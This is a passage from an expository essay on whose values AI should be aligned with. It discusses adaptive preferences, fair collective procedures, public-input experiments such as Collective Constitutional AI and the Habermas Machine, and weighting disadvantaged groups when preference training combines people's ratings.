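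But if everyone's agreement counts, Ruth's upbringing will affect the result. Nussbaum gives more weight to the agreement of people who are informed, equal and free from intimidation, and she acknowledges that these conditions closely resemble items on the list. Their agreement therefore can't provide fully independent support for the list, though it can show that people could live under it. Ruth's husband would also have to be part of the consensus, and Nussbaum concedes that she has mostly considered what women come to want for themselves, not what men are willing to grant them.

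Protecting capabilities without requiring anyone to use them limits the harm if whoever chose them is mistaken. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. If she has overrated schooling, women like Ruth will leave an opportunity unused, which is much less serious than a government forcing them into classrooms.

The same restraint lets past disadvantage keep influencing people's choices. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. An AI that told all of them about the option and then respected their decisions might leave much of that pattern in place. It could press the poorer teenagers harder to stay, but somebody would have to decide how hard, and Nussbaum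 leaves such decisions to each society's citizens, legislatures and courts.

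## The view that fair collective procedures should decide

Some political philosophers think the most important issue is how citizens should decide questions such as how hard an AI should press poorer teenagers to stay at school. In their view, an AI system should follow whatever principles a fair collective procedure produces, because nobody is in a position to choose the principles for everyone else.

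The factory's owner, for example, has a stake in any judgment about whose values power has distorted. But people can sometimes agree on how to settle a question when they can't agree on the answer. Two sisters who inherit their mother's furniture can agree that one will divide it into two lots and the other will choose first, even if they disagree about what the piano is worth.

John Rawls distinguished procedures that make their results fair, such as a fair lottery, from procedures that can produce the wrong result even when properly followed, such as a criminal trial. No separate fact settles who ought to win a lottery, but a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a properly run trial can still convict an innocent person. If a vote on how AI should behave is like the lottery, nobody has grounds for complaint once everyone has had an equal say. But the public can be wrong if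 the vote is like the trial, and the influence of the wealthy may have made the mistake more likely.

### Three routes to fair principles

Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. He doubts that any current theory is wholly true, since each of the main Western ones either has implications that seem badly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Political philosophers have long faced the same problem with the state, and Gabriel takes three possible solutions from them.

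One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, the kind of agreement that Nussbaum hoped for on her list of capabilities. Gabriel thinks the consensus should be global, because some societies endorse oppressive practices, decent societies come into conflict when their moralities differ, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. His leading candidate for its content is human rights. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance on what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

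People agree less about AI in particular than they seem to. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that the codes converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what these meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Any consensus will also reflect whatever influence the wealthy have had on everyone's convictions, as with Nussbaum's list.

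Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want safe AI and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep some control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of that last principle, an AI would not count as aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people.

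Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Across five studies, 2,508 people chose a rule for an AI assistant in a group game in which some players were better placed than others. People who did not know their own position were more likely to choose a rule under which the assistant helped the worst-off player, and many kept to it after learning their position. But the experiment hid only people's positions, while Rawls's veil would also hide what employers or parents had taught them to value. People cannot forget those values on request, so someone else has to work out what they would choose without them.

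The remaining option is to combine people's actual views. An AI could do this by continuously adding up their preferences, but Gabriel sees formidable obstacles. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings meets even a few mild conditions of reasonableness. Gabriel is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on the principles themselves. A vote can show that people have endorsed a principle, and their endorsement makes it binding in a way that a philosopher's good argument does not.

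Gabriel requires that whichever process people use give no party an arbitrary advantage, produce detailed guidance, include everyone willing to cooperate, and cope with the possibility that nearly everyone is making a serious moral mistake. The last requirement, which a simple vote would not meet, shows that he wants the process to help people reach the right answer as well as treat them fairly.

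### Norms for the job an AI does

People also have to decide what to vote on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the goal of aligning one powerful AI with the combined preferences of humanity. It proposes many AI systems, each following standards suited to its social role. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards. A maths tutor and a tax adviser would follow different rules, and a general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, whatever its user preferred at that moment.

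They also argue that current training confuses what people prefer with what they would accept as a rule for everybody. A man might prefer a tax adviser who helps him hide income, and still agree that tax advisers shouldn't do that. A developer learns his preference by asking which of two answers he likes better, and the rule he would accept by asking what standard tax advisers should meet.

This distinction could weaken the factory owner's campaign, because workers who have turned against the union may still agree that a chatbot should be honest and describe both sides fairly. To influence the chatbot, someone would have to persuade the town that chatbots should take the employer's side, which is harder to argue for in public.

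But roles have histories too. Being a wife is a social role, and Ruth sincerely agrees with her neighbours about the standards for a good one. People who gave orders usually had more say over the ideal of a good assistant than the servants and secretaries who took them. Negotiation creates a further difficulty because its result depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If a company can release its system anyway, and the people affected can't stop it, the company has little reason to concede much.

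### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried to train a language model on principles from the public, which they believe nobody had done before. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

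A program then sorted the voters into two clusters by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two clusters' agreement rates and kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both clusters. This is stricter than majority rule, because a minority that strongly disliked a popular statement could keep it out. But a minority could not get its own principle in if the majority disliked it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nonetheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

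Anthropic trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas, though the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. Giving Americans a say in how a chatbot should behave did not bring its opinions closer to theirs, which fits the distinction between liking an answer and accepting a standard.

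OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked people about answers instead of principles. The roughly 1,000 participants were in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might disagree about the best response. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's written specification, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

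The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the specification. Some of the agreement may therefore be with earlier raters rather than with the specification. The participants also never reviewed the whole specification, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

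For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, including samples representative of Britain and the United States. Participants held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, rated the answers, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses those sentences. Almost half of the participants (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only quality that more than a quarter mentioned. 18% objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users, and some suspected designers, companies, governments or religious bodies of causing the bias. One participant asked for impartiality specifically because rich and powerful countries have so much influence.

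On other points, people wanted opposite things. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them, often as censorship. These figures are rough, since the answers averaged 40 words and two people who coded them independently agreed only moderately. Even so, a single reward model could not satisfy both sides.

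The same study found signs that ratings can reward what people say they don't want. In a sample of 50 conversations, 12 answers made factual claims, and 9 of those answers contained an error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Following these users' choices could make a model less truthful, although truthfulness is what people most often ask for.

None of these exercises required participants to discuss anything with each other. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine comes closer to a discussion (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free from coercion. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language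 model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

The studies involved 5,734 people in Britain, including a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 who were representative of the British population. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included dissenting views while keeping to the majority's position. Participants wrote to the machine rather than to each other, so nobody could interrupt, and an employee would not have known that his manager was in the group. But the mediator's developer decides how it summarises people's views, and so has some influence over what they agree to.

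Companies have since tried deliberation on AI itself. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and describes it in *People Shaping AI*. Participants received briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, questioned experts, and talked in small groups. They supported using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab planned another forum, with more companies, for 2026.

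In the largest recent exercise, nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI for a study that Anthropic published in March 2026, according to the company's *Societal Impacts*. The participants did not deliberate, and they were not a representative sample. People who don't use Claude had no part in the study, even if Claude affects them.

| Exercise | Who set the questions | What became of the result |
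|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers wrote 21 opening statements, and participants added others | Anthropic trained an experimental model, and later added one principle, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal review adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others |
| PRISM | Academic researchers wrote the survey, and participants chose what to discuss with the models | The researchers published the data |
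| Habermas Machine | Researchers at Google DeepMind | The questions concerned British public policy, so no developer had anything to adopt |
| Forum on AI agents | Stanford and the companies | The companies received it as advice |
| Anthropic's study of users | Anthropic | Anthropic uses what it learns as it sees fit |

No developer had to follow any of these results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but the company kept the final decision and was less willing to change its highest-ranking rules. It had some good reasons, since participants judged one prompt at a time and could not see, for example, that a permissive rule might let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Even so, a company that adopts only the results it agrees with is relying on its own judgment, and the case for fair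 procedures was that nobody's judgment should settle the matter. Anthropic is open about relying on its own judgment. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, though people outside the company contributed to it.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more binding arrangement, in which a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after three months of briefings on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions, and the federal government would buy AI only from companies that had trained their models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but few would want to lose the contracts. AI companies could submit their own constitutions, while a member of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit one. Experts from government and industry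 would prepare the briefings. Companies would therefore still have considerable influence over the options, although the council would make the final decision.

### A jury that changes with the times

The result of even a fair vote goes out of date as people's values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found AI research had succeeded immediately and aligned a widely used AI with their own values. People today would find that AI's values repressive, and its influence would have slowed the changes that led people to see them that way. Freedman's method makes it cheap to update an AI's values. Without it, developers may put off updates because collecting everyone's preferences again and retraining is expensive.

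The method begins with comparisons from many people and learns a small number, *K*, of dimensions on which their preferences differ. Each dimension has a function *v* that scores any answer *a*. Each person *n* then needs only a set of weights *w*, and a personal reward model predicts how much that person would like the answer:

$$R_n(a) = w_{n1}v_1(a) + w_{n2}v_2(a) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(a)$$

When a user asks a question, the language model writes several possible answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Language models tend to write near-copies of the same answer, and adding a near-copy doesn't change the result under this rule. Some years later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The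 method keeps the old dimensions and estimates only the new people's weights, which may take as few as ten comparisons per person.

Freedman tested this on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using six moral concerns as the dimensions. The sixteenth-century traditionalists had average weights of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on authority, and the twenty-first-century progressives had 1.2 and −0.4. On those two concerns alone, an answer that scores −1 for equality and 2 for authority would get 3.4 from the average traditionalist and −2.0 from the average progressive.

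Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four of the voting rules Freedman used, but mixed juries did not. On a question about gender equality, mixed juries most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer under two of the rules and the twentieth-century jury's favourite under the other two. The weights were invented, so these results aren't evidence about real people in any century, but they show that the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome when jurors disagree deeply.

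Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can fall behind. Suppose the public's values move by at most δ between one round of recruitment and the next, and the jury keeps members from the last ω rounds. Keeping the older members then adds at most

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the distance between the jury's values and the public's, or 4.5δ for a jury that goes back ten rounds. A jury that goes back fewer rounds is more up to date, but it has fewer members and so represents the public less accurately.

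Regular updates would partly answer the worry that an AI could preserve the effects of a campaign long after it had ended. If opinion in the factory town recovered, the jury's opinion would recover too. But the method follows opinion in any direction, including from modern values back to sixteenth-century ones. If a new campaign changed people's minds, the next jury would reflect the change. Another problem is that the dimensions are fixed. If nobody in the first group disagreed about the treatment of animals, for example, the method might learn no dimension on which later jurors could express a new concern about it. Freedman warns that the people who choose the jurors, questions and voting rule are also making moral decisions, and that an appearance of democracy could hide an unrepresentative result.

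### Equal voices and unequal pasts

Suppose Ruth and her husband both joined a council like Frazier's, where the chair gives them equal time and each has one vote. Ruth argues that wives should obey their husbands, and votes accordingly. The council's rules do nothing about the inequality between them, which dates from when she was a girl.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this kind of objection in *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), an imagined exchange between an activist and someone who believes in reasoned public discussion. The activist first complains that powerful people make many decisions in private. Opening their meetings to everyone would not be enough, because people with money, time and connections would still have more influence. Even if everyone could take part equally, the participants would usually have to take existing institutions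 for granted, and they might all think in terms that hide an injustice from them. For example, rich and poor people may agree that the remedy for poverty is to teach the poor more skills, without asking whether there are enough decent jobs.

The public-input trials are open to the complaint about agendas. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The Stanford lab's earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, described the subject as questions the industry was already considering. Those questions assume that companies will build the agents. Participants in Anthropic's trial could propose how a chatbot should behave, but not who should own it or profit from it.

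The complaint about shared assumptions is harder to answer, because better rules for the meeting would not solve the problem. Methods that look for common ground may make it worse. The score in Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements that both clusters accepted, and if Marx was right about ruling ideas, some of those statements are the ones that most need questioning. Young still supported deliberation, but she thought that protest from outside is also needed to expose what the people in the meeting take for granted, and that the two activities will always be in some tension. A developer following her advice would have to listen to people who refused to join its panel as well as those who accepted.

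In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argues that people in group deliberation don't listen to everyone equally, and that privileged people have had more practice at arguing in calm, general terms. She cites research on American juries, in which men and people with high-status jobs tended to talk more and were more likely to lead. Sanders would put more weight on testimony, in which people describe their own lives without first having to show that they speak for the common good.

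Later experiments give her some support. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put people into 94 groups of five to decide how to redistribute income. In groups that had few women and decided by majority vote, women spoke for much less than their share of the time. The gap largely disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, or when groups that decided by majority vote had many women. So inequality in the wider society does affect who speaks, but the rules of the discussion influence how much.

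But a gap in speaking time need not change the result. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 Deliberative Polls, which use the same method as the forum on AI agents. In 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, they checked whether the group's average opinion moved towards the initial views of its more advantaged members. They found no strong or regular movement of that kind, and the slight pattern they did find went the other way. James Fishkin, who co-wrote the paper, created Deliberative Polling and directs the Stanford lab, so he has an interest in the result. Deliberative Polls also have trained moderators and balanced briefings, and an ordinary meeting might do worse. Still, this is a large body of evidence against the claim that discussion generally lets advantaged people win over the rest.

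The study does not answer the objection about Ruth, because it measured how far people moved during the discussion. If workers had adopted their employer's opinions before they arrived, they would not move towards him, and the researchers would record no domination. Good briefings might still correct false beliefs, though a weekend's discussion may be too short to change loyalties that people have had since childhood.

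In *What Sort of Equality Does Deliberative Democracy Require?* (1997), the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that deliberation is legitimate only if people have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. Besides equal access to the meeting, people need enough resources to take part, the skills to make an argument in terms that others will recognise, and the capacity to form preferences that are really their own.

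The last requirement brings back the problem fair procedures were meant to avoid, since somebody would have to judge whether Ruth's preferences are her own. The other requirements are easier to check. Organisers can find out whether participants left school early, can afford a day off work or depend on someone else in the room for their income, without judging anyone's opinions. They can pay participants, offer childcare, seat employees apart from their employers and let participants add to the agenda, but they can't make up for the schooling some participants missed. Knight and Johnson expect governments to do that by redistributing money and education, but voters would have to support this with the values they already have.

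## Giving disadvantaged groups more weight when preferences are combined

Equalising schooling and income through politics could take decades. A developer that wants disadvantaged people to have more influence over an AI system can act sooner by counting their preferences more heavily when it combines them with other people's. The developer would not have to judge whether anyone's preferences are really their own.

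### Weighted sums, maximin and leximin

Suppose person *i* gets an amount of satisfaction, or utility, $u_i(a)$ from an answer *a*. One method is to give each person a weight $w_i$ and choose the answer with the highest weighted sum:

$$W(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary utilitarian total. Another method, maximin, is to work out how much each answer gives the group *g* that it serves worst, and choose the answer for which that amount is highest:

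$$\max_a\ \min_g\ u_g(a)$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of its 100 users have high incomes, and it can lead with one of three topics. The utilities here are invented:

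| Leading topic | High-income students (80) | Low-income students (20) | Average, equal weights | Average, low-income students counted twice | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 60 | 0 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| Merit scholarships | 55 | 25 | 49 | 45 | 25 |
| Pell Grant | 30 | 100 | 44 | 53 | 30 |

With equal weights the developer would choose merit scholarships. If it counted low-income students twice or used maximin, it would choose the Pell Grant.

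Leximin adds a tie-breaker to maximin. If two answers do equally well for the group they serve worst, the developer compares how well they serve the next group up, and so on. A second Pell Grant answer worth 30 to high-income students and 80 to low-income students would tie with the first under maximin but lose to it under leximin.

The Pell Grant answer serves high-income students worst. If it were worth only 20 points to them, a developer using maximin would switch to merit scholarships, and each low-income student would lose 75 points while each high-income student gained 35. Maximin favours the poor only if the developer measures how well people's lives are going, but AI researchers usually measure how well an answer suits people.

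### Reasons for counting some people more

Derek Parfit described the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, a developer should favour low-income students even when high-income students would gain equally from an answer. The view concerns people's whole lives, so it would not support switching to merit scholarships to spare high-income students some boredom.

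Extra weight could also compensate a group for having been given too little weight in the past. If a developer had spent years counting each manager in the factory town eight times, counting them once would stop the bias but wouldn't undo any effects the earlier answers had on the town. Giving workers extra weight for a period might make up for those effects. Compensation justifies extra weight only until the developer has made up for the past bias, while priority to the worst off justifies it for as long as they remain worse off.

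Standpoint theory offers a reason based on what disadvantaged groups know. Marxists had argued that workers were well placed to understand capitalism, and feminist thinkers such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins extended the idea to women. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, their principal claim is that the positions of people who lack privilege can become good starting points for studying society, including its privileged members. People who claim benefits, for example, may know things about how a benefits office treats the public that its managers don't. That would justify giving their answers extra weight on questions about the office, but not on unrelated questions.

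Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, stresses that the original theorists interpreted marginalised people's beliefs critically rather than simply accepting them. On this account, people have to achieve a standpoint, often by discussing their experiences together and working out what causes them, and being marginalised is not enough. A rater who compares answers alone at home has usually not done this. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright worries that elites will decide who has achieved a standpoint, and proposes asking instead how most members of the group would vote. Weighted ratings fit Bright's version better, but they would then include any false beliefs that most of the group holds.

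### The voting rule already in preference training

A developer that pools everyone's ratings has already adopted a rule for combining them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors reflects this implicit rule, not society's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. Their proof assumes a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula and unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

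Suppose 60 raters put essay tips first, merit scholarships second and the Pell Grant third. The other 40 put merit scholarships first, the Pell Grant second and essay tips third.

| | Against essay tips | Against scholarships | Against Pell Grant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Merit scholarships | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Pell Grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

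Merit scholarships win, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer essay tips. If the developer had never asked about the Pell Grant, essay tips would have won. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the result, even if every rater has the same weight.

Among the original 80 high-income and 20 low-income students, essay tips would win 80% of comparisons with the Pell Grant. A developer who knew the students' utilities would have to count each low-income student one and a half times to put the Pell Grant first. A developer who had only the comparisons would have to count each of them more than four times, because a comparison shows which topic a student prefers but not how much she needs it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count's tendency to give extreme preferences less weight can also be useful, since serving whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

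Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce users' satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any model could give its users and the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a different model could give users twice as much utility on average.

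They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number *s* for how reliably people pick what they like better. Suppose *s* is 5. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, while the majority cares so little that it picks A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons, as every other answer does. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can find out which answer is A, however many people take part. Gölz and colleagues prove that with enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

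$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 when *s* is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average, achieves this limit. Ordinary RLHF can be about twice as bad when people choose reliably. It can be far worse when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, although the proof uses a case where raters mostly compare answers that the model would rarely give. Average utility gives nobody priority, so even a developer who rejects extra weights has a reason to ask people how much an answer matters to them.

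### Experiments with groups of raters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds maximin into training. The method trains several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, and retrains each model on its assigned raters, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step, to do better for whichever group the model currently serves worst.

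In a small test with GPT-2, a model from 2019, 80% of the preference data favoured cheerful film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced cheerful reviews that were too long, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both cheerful and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were the same size, but with 42% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times as large as the minority.

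On one set of preferences, the maximin model's answers beat the original model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards, while answers from ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority did so 45% of the time. But the maximin raters seem to have come from two equal groups, so it is fairer to compare maximin with ordinary RLHF on equal groups, which scored 52%. Chakraborty and colleagues used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the answers. Their results are stronger evidence that a single reward model can fail a minority than that maximin is much better.

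Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's. The way the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict on each answer. Most of this benefit probably came from keeping information about the minority's views rather than from having more data, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well even though it left only one label per answer.

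Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may reflect White participants' views of emotional awareness more closely than Black participants' views. A developer that gave Black raters more weight could therefore see its model's scores fall because of the scoring method.

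Some recent methods give different people different answers, so groups don't have to compete over a single one. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reflect the views of particular countries. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) match the best possible distortion guarantee for every group on a list, even when the same person belongs to several groups. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with a random choice than with Nash learning trained on the whole population's preferences.

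In the college example, this approach would let the chatbot tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and give everyone else essay tips. But the chatbot would need information about who has a low income, which some students may not want to share. Giving people separate answers also doesn't work when they need to reach one decision together, such as whether the factory should have a union.

### What weights cannot undo

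Weights can correct unequal counting, but the owner's campaign in the factory town changed what the workers themselves said. If the developer now counts each worker *w* times and each manager once, support for the union is

$$\frac{28w + 2}{80w + 20}$$

This is 30% when *w* is 1 and 34% when *w* is 10. It can never exceed the 35% among workers alone, so no amount of extra weight for workers would make the AI favour the union. The developer could restore the original 58% by counting each of the 30 remaining supporters about 3.2 times, whatever their job. But to choose that weight, it would already have to know that 58% was the right figure, and then it would not need the ratings.

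The clustering in MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their answers, so it would probably put the 30 supporters in one group and the 70 opponents in the other. If everyone cared equally about the matter, a developer using maximin would have the chatbot give each side's answer half the time. That is closer to 58% than 30% is, but the split would be the same if only three supporters were left. The method would give the same weight to any three people with unusual opinions, and it wouldn't help the union if the owner had converted everybody.

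Extra weight can even amplify adaptive preferences. Suppose a developer asks 100 women in Ruth's district whether a chatbot should advise wives to obey their husbands. Forty of them left school early, as Ruth did, and 30 of those say yes. Of the 60 who stayed at school, 18 say yes. With equal weights, 48% are in favour. If the developer gives triple weight to the women who left school early, to make up for their disadvantage, 60% are in favour and the chatbot learns to recommend obedience. This effect is stronger when hardship has led more of the disadvantaged group to accept its position.

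A defender of weighting could reply that the developer should give priority to these women's health, education and safety rather than their stated preferences. That would avoid the problem, but the developer would then be following a standard like Nussbaum's list and would face the same question of who should write it. Weighting stated preferences works best where disadvantaged people know what they need but too few of them are in the data, as with the low-income students, who still wanted to hear about the Pell Grant.

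### Who belongs to the group, and who speaks for it

Someone also has to decide which groups get extra weight. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this choice at an earlier stage, when a developer can afford human labels for only a fifth of its comparisons and an AI model must guess the rest. They measured each person's utility *U* by how accurately the labels matched that person's preferences, and chose which labels to buy by maximising, apart from a small constant added to *U*,

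$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

When ρ is 1, this is a weighted sum. Lowering ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences the labels represent badly, and a very negative ρ brings it close to maximin.

Ding and colleagues gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of a set of simulated people. With ρ at 1, that group's utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points and it received over a third of the human labels. Average utility fell, and so did the utility of the worst-served tenth, most of whom were outside the favoured group. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced these losses and left the favoured group about 4 points better off than under equal weights. But in models trained on the resulting data, changing the weights and ρ shifted no measure by more than 0.13 points. A developer could therefore announce that it gives a group extra weight without changing its AI much.

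Members of a group also disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured how much people in the same group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black participants all scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Giving a divided group extra weight mostly helps its majority, or whichever members happen to be raters. The philosopher Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that people often reach positions of influence through some earlier advantage, so deferring to them can work against the group they appear to represent. Rating work is similarly selective, since it requires a computer and spare time. If five of 100 raters come from a disadvantaged group and each counts ten times, the result moves by about seven percentage points when one of them changes her mind.

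A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting more people from the group instead of giving extra weight to a few people's answers. It can also look for differences within the group, for example between workers who depend on overtime and workers who want shorter hours. But each time it divides the group further, it must decide again who is disadvantaged.

### Strategic answers and equal votes

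Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the three-way Borda example, the 60 raters who liked essay tips best could claim to prefer the Pell Grant to merit scholarships. Merit scholarships would fall from 70% to 40%, and essay tips would win. Under maximin, people gain by exaggerating how badly an answer serves them. If the high-income students claimed that the Pell Grant answer was worth only 10 to them, a developer using maximin would choose merit scholarships, which are worth 55 to them. Extra weights also give people a reason to pose as members of the favoured group.

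*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a trade-off between removing raters' incentive to lie and serving people well. It uses a cautious estimate of the median, which changes little when a few raters exaggerate. But a median can ignore a 20% minority with urgent needs, the kind of group that weighting should help. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes giving each group influence at least roughly in proportion to its size, and limiting what a group can gain by manipulation. For now, most paid raters probably don't know how the developer combines their answers, and each has little influence. An employers' association that organised thousands of ratings would be a more serious threat.

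Unequal weights also depart from the principle of one person, one vote. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they would judge better. Standpoint theory can support a similar argument for giving disadvantaged people more weight, and anyone who rejects Mill's proposal as an insult to everyone else's equal standing has some reason to reject this argument too. Giving priority to the worst off is easier to reconcile with equal standing, because it doesn't imply that anyone's judgment is better.

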